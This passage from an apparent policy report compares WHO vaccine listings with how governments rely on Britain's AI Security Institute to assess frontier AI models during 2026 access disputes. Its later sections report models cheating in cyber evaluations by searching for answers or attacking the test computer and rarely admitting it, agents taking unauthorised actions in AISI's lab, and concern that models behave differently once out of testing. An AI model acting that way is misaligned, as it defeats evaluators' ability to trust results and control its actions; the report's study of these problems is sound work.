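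On 11 May a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said officials had met Anthropic four or five times. The talks had not yet covered access, according to Statement's *Brussels Negotiates AI Access with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Sharecast News (2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile offering the Commission its new cyber security model. That month Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier responded to the impasse by citing the Commission's coming powers.

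Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask again, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). A few days later, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The offer had still not led to access by 1 July (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). By then, the US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models.

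The EU had reason to want the model both to assess its danger and to find flaws in the software of European hospitals and power companies. AISI's report could help only with the first. It gave European officials an independent measure of the danger, although they could not check it or run their own tests. Finding the flaws would require the model itself. Countries in COVAX had similarly needed both WHO's assessment and the doses, and a place in Project Glasswing was more like a delivery of doses.

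The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious, because each new user makes it more likely that somebody will leak or misuse a dangerous model. Bailey, who wanted more international cooperation, accepted that some restriction was important. But that risk does not explain why dozens of private organizations should get access before an EU agency.

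### A capability report is not an authorization

AISI measured what Mythos Preview could do but did not say whether the model was safe or whether anyone should release it. AISI does not compare its work with a WHO listing, so this report infers the comparison below from the two sets of documents.

| | WHO's emergency listing of a vaccine | AISI's April report on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the likely benefits in this emergency outweigh the risks? | How well can the model carry out cyberattacks? |
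| Verdict | WHO lists the vaccine or refuses | None |
| Conditions of use | Age groups, doses, monitoring | None, only general security advice for organizations |
| Duties of the developer | More data by set dates | None |
| New versions | WHO must approve major changes | AISI tested a newer version later |
| Expiry | Usually 12 months | None |

The report also covers only one kind of danger. It has no results on biological weapons, for example, or on whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop a criminal from using the model. AISI noted that the same abilities could help defenders, but did not weigh that benefit against the risk.

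AISI's next major test showed that such a report does little to settle how widely a model is released. On 30 April it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found the two models comparable, but Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. GPT-5.5 was already on general release, as Willison (2026) pointed out, with safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI later found that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, which makes the contrast less stark, but nobody had that comparison in April.

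A government could not have decided from AISI's reports alone whether either model should be available in its country. It would also have had to estimate how well its own companies were defended, how far it could trust the developer's safeguards and how much its defenders stood to gain. The EMA left governments a similar choice over age limits for the AstraZeneca vaccine, but it had quantified both the risks and the benefits, whereas AISI had measured only part of the risk.

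AISI could not have imposed conditions on Anthropic. It saw the model because Anthropic agreed to show it. In September Anthropic launched a later version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

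## June to October 2026: foreign evaluators lose and regain access to new models

AISI cannot compel developers to give it access to their models, so it depends on voluntary agreements with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Between June and October 2026, the US government also began to influence which foreigners could access new American models. This affected any country that relied on AISI, because AISI cannot report on a model it has not had access to.

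### The June export directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

AISI and other outside groups tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. On the day of the release, AISI's red team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that AISI had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) within hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes allowed malicious multi-step tasks.

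Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

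The department was apparently reacting to a different jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding, because weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so other countries had no official account to compare with Anthropic's. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak AISI had reported on 9 June was more worrying, and no government had acted on it.

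The legal basis was also new. The department cited its powers over technologies essential to national security and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, but it had never used those powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously held that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

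The security case for acting was reasonable. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But a jailbreak works for anybody with an account, so a ban on foreigners would not have stopped an American criminal, and it kept allied governments from using the models for defence. For that reason, a critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim.

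On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The department had assessed the risk that the model would reach people who should not have it, and it exempted organizations named in an annex to its letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the exempted organizations were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

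The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some US organizations and said it was still working with the government on access for foreign partners.

### Britain and the EU turn to Washington

The EU had the least time to benefit from its success, because the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. The Irish Times reported that the European Commission had already gained access, but The Next Web quoted an ENISA spokesperson as saying that the two sides were still agreeing on conditions. The EU therefore probably lost the offer before it had working access.

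European officials now had to negotiate with the US government as well as with Anthropic. By 25 June they had held talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, which ENISA did not receive.

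Britain had a closer relationship with Anthropic but did no better in June. Its government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. If that source was right, AISI's help in testing the safeguards earned Britain no special treatment.

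IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a useful objection to treating this as a European problem, because the models were just as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan. That was true for the first two weeks, but from 26 June American organizations had Mythos 5 back and foreign ones did not.

### Mythos 5.1 goes out without a British test

AISI tested Mythos 5 even though the US review had left the model restricted to selected American organizations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had worse access to the next version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September.

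The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, though it had given the model to comparable American organizations. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI until after release, according to The Next Web's summary of that report. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

Anthropic may have been worried about the tests. In August AISI reported that agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. But a general concern about outside testing would not explain why American organisations got the model.

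Pressure from Washington is a likelier explanation. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American developers. But there cannot have been a complete ban on British testing, because AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed this out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and added that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

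The timing raises a question about AISI's independence, because an evaluator that needs developers' goodwill has a reason to be lenient with them. AISI still published its criticism in August, and there is no evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in response. But a country relying on AISI would want to know that a developer could not respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model from AISI.

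### The White House asks for the first look

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

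US officials said they made the request to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave Politico another reason, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

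The first reason is partly persuasive. A model that is very good at finding flaws will find them in American power stations and banks, and the US government would like to fix those before anyone else learns of them. It is less clear why testing by a close ally would endanger the repairs. A head start for US agencies also helps only if AISI gets access before the public does. By the time Politico published its report, the companies had launched all three models.

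The official's second reason is about who owns the technology, and a foreign evaluator can do nothing to address it. That reason also seems inconsistent with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had finished testing that model first.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request. Developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

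*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days until access was restored. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer. The White House must have made its request before 24 September, possibly before the launches. The reversal removed an objection to OpenAI and Anthropic showing AISI their next models, but nothing obliged them to do so.

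### What a country relying on AISI would have had

For a country with no testers of its own, each gap left a different hole in the evidence.

| Gap | Evidence from AISI | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July | Davies's public remarks about Fable 5's original safeguards | Anthropic's account of the Amazon report and of CAISI's tests |
| Mythos 5.1, from 1 September | Tests of earlier versions | Anthropic's own assessment |
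| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from 22 September | Apparently no test before release | The companies' own documents and anything US agencies chose to publish |

In June, such a country had nothing to decide while the models were off. It faced a harder decision on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned with a new safeguard that Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also said that CAISI, the American testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention AISI or say whether the jailbreak that Davies had described still worked. A government that had read his remarks would have known about a weakness in the old safeguards, but not whether the new ones shared it.

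In July 2026, a country relying on AISI had only a developer's one-line summary of what another government's testers had concluded. South Africa had to wait for the FDA to decide on the Baltimore vaccine batches in 2021, but it could check the FDA's data afterwards.

Anthropic reported that in simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. It cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. A country that relied on AISI because it did not want to take a developer's word now had little besides Anthropic's results to go on. AISI's results for Mythos 5 could not replace tests of Mythos 5.1, since the model had evidently changed a good deal between versions.

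Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, which lowered the stakes. Most governments did not have to decide whether to let their citizens use it, but they still had to consider how much damage it could do if somebody stole or misused it.

The September launches would have caused more difficulty. AISI could presumably test a model that was already on sale, as any customer could, but businesses would be using it before the results came out. AISI might also lack the special access that developers give to trusted testers, such as a version without safeguards. American tests could have served a relying country as well as British ones, but only if the US government published or shared them, and its stated aim was to protect American systems first.

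### Would a legal right to test be enough?

Chatham House, a British think tank, had warned after the June episode that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the omission of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, even the United States could not simply substitute its own testing for Britain's.

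Other commentators thought Britain's approach was insecure. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. Sandle reported that Britain's technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Reuters in August that the government would consider regulation if it seemed the right way to maintain its visibility into frontier AI.

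The EU already has such a law. Its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, under published rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the American system of early government access, which depends on a classified threshold. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

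None of these commentators mentions WHO, whose listing is also voluntary. But vaccine makers needed a listing to sell to COVAX, while AI developers lose no comparable sales by skipping AISI's tests. A British law could give developers a reason to cooperate by requiring a test before they sell a model in Britain.

Such a law would remove the need for developers' goodwill, but not for American consent. While the June directive was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully have shown Mythos 5 to a British tester without a US licence, whatever British law required. It would have had to keep the model out of Britain, and AISI still could not have tested it. If a model were restricted to American partners, even the threat of losing British customers would carry little weight.

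Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it support private testing companies and do more research on verification, including ways to trace what AI agents do. This would make AISI more useful in the long run, and its free testing software already helps other countries' institutes. But a relying state would still not know whether a particular model released that week was dangerous. AISI needs access to the model to judge that, so Britain needs an understanding with Washington that survives changes in an administration's views. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that by October the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

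## Which national decisions a frontier AI release can outpace

In 2021, no COVID-19 vaccine could lawfully enter a country until somebody there approved it, even if that only meant signing an import permit, so a government that did nothing kept the vaccine out. But an AI model that runs on its developer's computers can reach users in most countries on launch day without any decision by their governments.

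### Who can stop a release

China comes closest to having an approval step like the one for vaccines. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that this registration process has become a licensing regime, with a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use. The institute was warning the US government not to vet models, so it had reason to emphasize the worst aspects of China's system. The rule covers services offered to the public in China and gives other countries no say over Chinese models.

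The EU's AI Act does not make developers of the most advanced general-purpose models wait for approval, but they must notify the European Commission that they are building such a model, test it for weaknesses, and assess and reduce any large-scale risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's escalating powers. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

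Only China's government has formal powers over general-purpose models comparable to the EU's, but the EU's powers will probably work slowly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the first tool of choice, with formal powers to follow if talks are not enough. Christoph draws a comparison with the Commission's enforcement of its rules for the largest online platforms, which began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them working on AI safety. The office could ask to see a new model within days, but forcing a developer to withdraw one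 would probably take months.

President Trump set up a voluntary procedure in the United States by executive order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The 30 days therefore end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

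The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, and Just Security, a legal journal, adds that Trump could not have created one without a law authorizing it. Yet the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the procedure is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, two weeks after an export directive shut down Anthropic's newest models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress opposes the administration, and some of the abuses it fears are hypothetical. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor's models shut down, so its consent is weak evidence that the procedure is voluntary.

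Other governments can learn little from an American clearance without seeing the framework used to test the model. WHO published the standard a vaccine had to meet, but the Trump administration finished its testing framework in August and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, 28 organizations from the left and right had asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders could not tell whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

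The White House also has an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the White House published dates for carrying it out. By the end of 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

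However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the published commitments requires an audit before release. The audits may help relying states by showing over time whether a company can be trusted, but they will not show whether to accept a particular model in the week it is released.

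Britain has no power to license a frontier model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) explains that the country relies on its existing regulators for each sector. AISI could learn that a model is dangerous before any other body in the world does and still be unable to delay the launch.

### Tests without a pass mark

Most other countries have even less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the findings for each place.

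The study found 136 provisions on testing AI models or checking claims about them, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's 2025 framework act. (The study's abstract mentions only the EU.) Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had bills that would add such duties, but none had passed. South Africa, whose medicines regulator had refused Sputnik V and the suspect Baltimore batches, had no rules on general-purpose AI in any area the study covered.

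Ninety of the 136 provisions let organizations assess themselves, 30 allow for an independent assessor, and some allow both. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

Schwab and colleagues also found that the great majority of government provisions requiring tests name a type of test but give no benchmark, threshold or definition of failure. The COVID-19 vaccines had a recommended minimum efficacy of 50 percent. A government that learns a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts has no similar figure to compare the result with, so even an excellent report does not settle its decision.

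Any fixed threshold would have gone out of date quickly. Little more than three months after Mythos Preview first completed AISI's 32-step network attack, four models on general release had also done it. A rule against releasing any model that could complete the attack would soon have covered much of the current range of frontier models. But a government could write down in advance which results would trigger a warning, a closer look or a temporary restriction, and revise the list as models improve.

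The study may understate what governments can do. It covers written rules rather than practice, and a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey". It also leaves out defence and national security law, which probably contains many emergency powers, including the kind behind the American export directive.

### What a state can still decide

A state with no approval step can still decide how its own institutions use a model and how to protect them from people who misuse it. A fast release puts some of these decisions under much more time pressure than others.

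**Government procurement** can wait, because a ministry does not have to buy a model just because the public is using it. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before the government uses their systems, and again after a major model update. New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that covers, among other things, whether a system resists being shut down. These rules apply only to the government and its suppliers. If updates arrive every few weeks, agencies will have to choose between rechecking constantly and staying on an older version.

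**Use by banks and critical infrastructure** can wait too, at least where a regulator already supervises the firms. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for example, tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cyber security of their AI suppliers every year. Several new models can come out between yearly reviews, so a supervisor worried about a particular release would have to ask firms not to use it until someone has assessed it.

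**Restrictions on a service** are more urgent, because the public may already be using it. A government can press the company to limit certain functions or block access from its territory, if its law allows. Australia's online safety standard, for instance, binds the supplier of an internet service, whoever built the model. A government can lift such a restriction if later tests are reassuring, so it can reasonably act on less evidence than a permanent ban would need. But a small country has little bargaining power with a developer that does not need its customers.

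A release outpaces **emergency security measures** more easily than any other national decision. Attackers can use a new model from the first day, but a hospital may need weeks to fix its software. Trump's June order gave American agencies 30 days to issue cyber-defence directives and set up a clearing house for finding and fixing software flaws. The order also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Thirty days is slow for responding to a launch but reasonable for preparing for the next one. A government without such a system would do better to build one now than to spend the time on a faster procedure for judging models.

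**Public warnings** need the least evidence and can go out fastest. British ministers warned companies eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Singapore's central bank advised financial firms two days later. A mistaken warning may create unnecessary work for firms, and they would learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms.

### How fast would a relying state have to be?

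Anthropic announced new models on at least four dates between April and November 2026. Those dates provide a rough check on how well outside assessment could keep up. A state that waited for a test as quick as AISI's six-day report on Mythos Preview, then made its own decision as quickly as the 15-day AstraZeneca clearances of 2021, would take about 21 days.

The table applies these times and the 30 days in the American order to each release, as if testers started on the day of the announcement. The comparison is an inference from the vaccine record, and no government has adopted it as a timetable.

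| Anthropic's announcement | Six-day report | National decision 15 days later | End of a 30-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Mythos Preview | 13 April | 28 April | 7 May |
| 9 June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 15 June | 30 June | 9 July |
| 1 September: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 7 September | 22 September | 1 October |
| 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 September | 13 October | 22 October |

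In spring and summer, either process would have finished well before Anthropic's next release. In September, the national decision would have come on the day Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and the 30-day test would have ended nine days later. The decision would still have been useful, because companies do not all switch to the newest model at once. But officials would already have been behind on reviewing Opus 5.5 and the two models OpenAI launched the same day.

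Finishing before the next release is also a low standard. The public could use Fable 5.1 throughout the three weeks a relying state spent deciding. The state would have needed the test results before launch to make any decision that depends on keeping a model from the public.

Early access would solve much of this, and AISI's six-day report may have depended on it. If testers had received each model 30 days before launch, they could have reported on launch day, though they would have had to test two sets of models at once from 23 August to 1 September. The relying state would then have needed only its own 15 days, or none if it had decided in advance how to respond to each possible result.

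### Kimi K3: a week to test, four days to act

Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July. A state that relied on that assessment and took 15 days from its publication to decide would have finished on 7 August, 11 days after the weights were due.

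CAISI (2026) reports that the two institutes found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, which by a rough calculation is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The institutes also tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

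This was reassuring about K3's ability but less so about its safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting attacks. The American models had their safeguards switched off for the tests, although their public versions keep them on. The comparison therefore shows what each model can do, not how much it would help a criminal. In practice, an attacker could get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

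The evidence was also thin. K3's hosting arrangements restricted the institutes to a selection of tests, and its overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. As in April, the simulated network had no defenders. Still, the institutes produced a usable warning in a week, before the only irreversible step.

Few governments could have used those four days to stop the release, and only China's had obvious power over Moonshot. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, six days after the weights were due. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence that lets other companies run the model on their own computers.

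After that, no government could recall K3 or decide who should have it. Restricting Moonshot's own service would have achieved little, since anyone with a copy could run it elsewhere and try to remove whatever safeguards it had. The EU could in principle order Moonshot to withdraw the model from its market, which might deter law-abiding companies from offering it, but criminals could keep their copies.

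Governments could still decide whether their ministries should use K3, whether banks and power companies could run it, and what to require of domestic companies that hosted it for others. They could also warn organizations with weak defences and speed up software fixes. These decisions were still worth making in August, even though the weights were already public, because most organizations that might adopt K3 presumably had not yet.

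The open release did make K3 easier for governments to test. Testing Mythos 5.1 required Anthropic's cooperation and possibly the US government's, but anyone with enough computing power could test K3 without asking Moonshot. A country without its own testers could ask several foreign institutes or universities to check the same weights, which Moonshot could not change once they had been downloaded.

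## How far the vaccine precedent carries over to AI

The vaccine record can guide AI decisions only where the two situations are similar. The table compares them on six points, and these comparisons are inferences from the cases.

| | WHO-listed vaccines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What does waiting cost? | Illness and deaths that the vaccine would have prevented | The gain over older models that people can already use, including help for defenders |
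| What standard does the assessment apply? | Likely benefits must outweigh the risks | No shared standard |
| Who pays for an error? | The relying state, under its indemnity agreement, and the people injured | Mostly the victims, who may live in another country |
| Can the state withdraw its acceptance? | Yes, for doses it has not used | Yes for an online service, but nobody can recall published weights |
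| Can the state refuse? | Yes, and refusal keeps the vaccine out | It can refuse to use the model, but attackers elsewhere may still have it |
| Does the evaluator have secure access? | Largely, because makers needed a listing to sell to COVAX | No, because access depends on the developer and sometimes on Washington |

The lack of a shared standard for AI is the biggest obstacle to copying the vaccine system. WHO's test was loose, but it produced a yes or a no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that AI developers mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and apply them differently. When a model crosses a threshold, some treat that as a reason not to release it, and others as a reason to add safeguards. Developers often leave out a safety margin for errors in the tests, and there is no agreed way to combine separate risks,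 such as hacking and biological weapons, into one verdict.

Aviation handles this differently. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a state already has a quick assessment and could ask for 30 more days of review. It should accept the assessment now if the benefit of acting 30 days sooner exceeds the expected harm that the review would prevent. That expected harm is the chance that the first assessment missed a serious harm, times the chance that more review would prevent it, times the size of the harm.

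The numbers in this example are invented. In an epidemic, a vaccine would save 10 lives a day, so delaying it 30 days for more review would lose 300 lives. There is a 5 percent chance that the vaccine has a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people before anyone stopped its use, and a 60 percent chance that the review would catch such a fault. On average, the review would save 30 lives, compared with the 300 lost to the delay. Waiting would make sense only if the chance of such a fault were above 50 percent.

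For the AI model, the gain is only $1 million a day, because people already have an older model that does most of the same work. A serious failure would cost $500 million.

| Invented case | Gain from accepting 30 days sooner | Fall in expected loss from more review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in an epidemic | 300 lives | 5% × 60% × 1,000 = 30 lives | Accept now |
| AI model with an ordinary risk of a hidden fault | $30 million | 5% × 60% × $500 million = $15 million | Accept now |
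| AI model whose abilities are the hazard | $30 million | 20% × 60% × $500 million = $60 million | Wait |
| The hazardous model, with three-quarters of the harm abroad | $30 million | $60 million in total, $15 million at home | Accept if only the harm at home counts, otherwise wait |
| The hazardous model, if refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm | $30 million | 10% × $60 million = $6 million | Accept now |

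The third row shows the main difference from vaccines. A vaccine does harm when something is wrong with it, such as contamination or a rare side effect, whereas a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous because of that ability. The example assumes that the ability raises the chance of serious harm from 5 to 20 percent, which is enough to make waiting the better choice. But the same ability also helps defenders. If hospitals and banks used the model to repair their software and the daily gain rose to $2 million, waiting and not waiting would be equally good.

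The fourth row covers errors that cross borders. A faulty vaccine mainly injures people in the country that accepted it, but someone can use an AI model in one country to attack another. A government that counts only the harm at home will therefore accept a model too early. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe the risks of AI as potentially "highly diffusive and contagious" and conclude that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

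In the last row, a country that refuses loses the whole benefit and removes little of the danger, because attackers elsewhere have the model anyway. So each country accepts. If similar countries could all wait and so keep the model from attackers, each would give up $30 million in benefit and avoid $60 million in harm. They would need the agreement of the country where the developer is based, which for most frontier models is the United States or China. A small state acting alone would probably do better to work on its defences.

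The result also changes if a release cannot be reversed. The loss in the second row is $500 million partly because the developer can switch the model off when something goes wrong. If the weights were public and the loss exceeded $1 billion, waiting would be better even for an ordinary fault, as long as the state could still delay publication.

Nobody can estimate the real numbers for AI with much confidence. In 2021 the EMA could compare blood clots with hospital admissions because it had counts of both. Carpenter and Ezell argue that it may be impossible to calculate the probability of some harms from AI, and that there may be others nobody has thought of yet. A ministry cannot use the calculation to decide what to do about a particular model, but can use it to see which assumptions matter.

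One of those assumptions is that more review has a 60 percent chance of preventing the harm. If the chance were 30 percent, the benefit of waiting in the third row would fall from $60 million to $30 million, the same as the cost. Poor tests therefore make waiting less worthwhile, as well as making a quick verdict less trustworthy.

### How far to trust the tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the computer running the test. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute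 tried to cheat*. AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that may miss some, so the true rates could be higher.

The 8 to 14 percent figures count attempts, not errors in AISI's published scores. AISI's staff read the records of each published evaluation to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. But with so few runs, one missed case could matter. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and if one of those successes were an undetected cheat, the correct count would be 2.

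When questioned, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has to check by hand, and it warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time to do so. Cheating had already significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing group. A relying state that wants a report within six days may be asking evaluators to skip the checks that make the report reliable.

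Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so a test for dangerous abilities would overstate the danger. Other problems can make a model look safer than it is. AISI has found that tests usually limit how much computing an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. An attacker with a larger computing budget might therefore do better than the published score. Carpenter and Ezell also cite concerns that training could lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards, whereas a vaccine cannot change its effects because it is in a trial.

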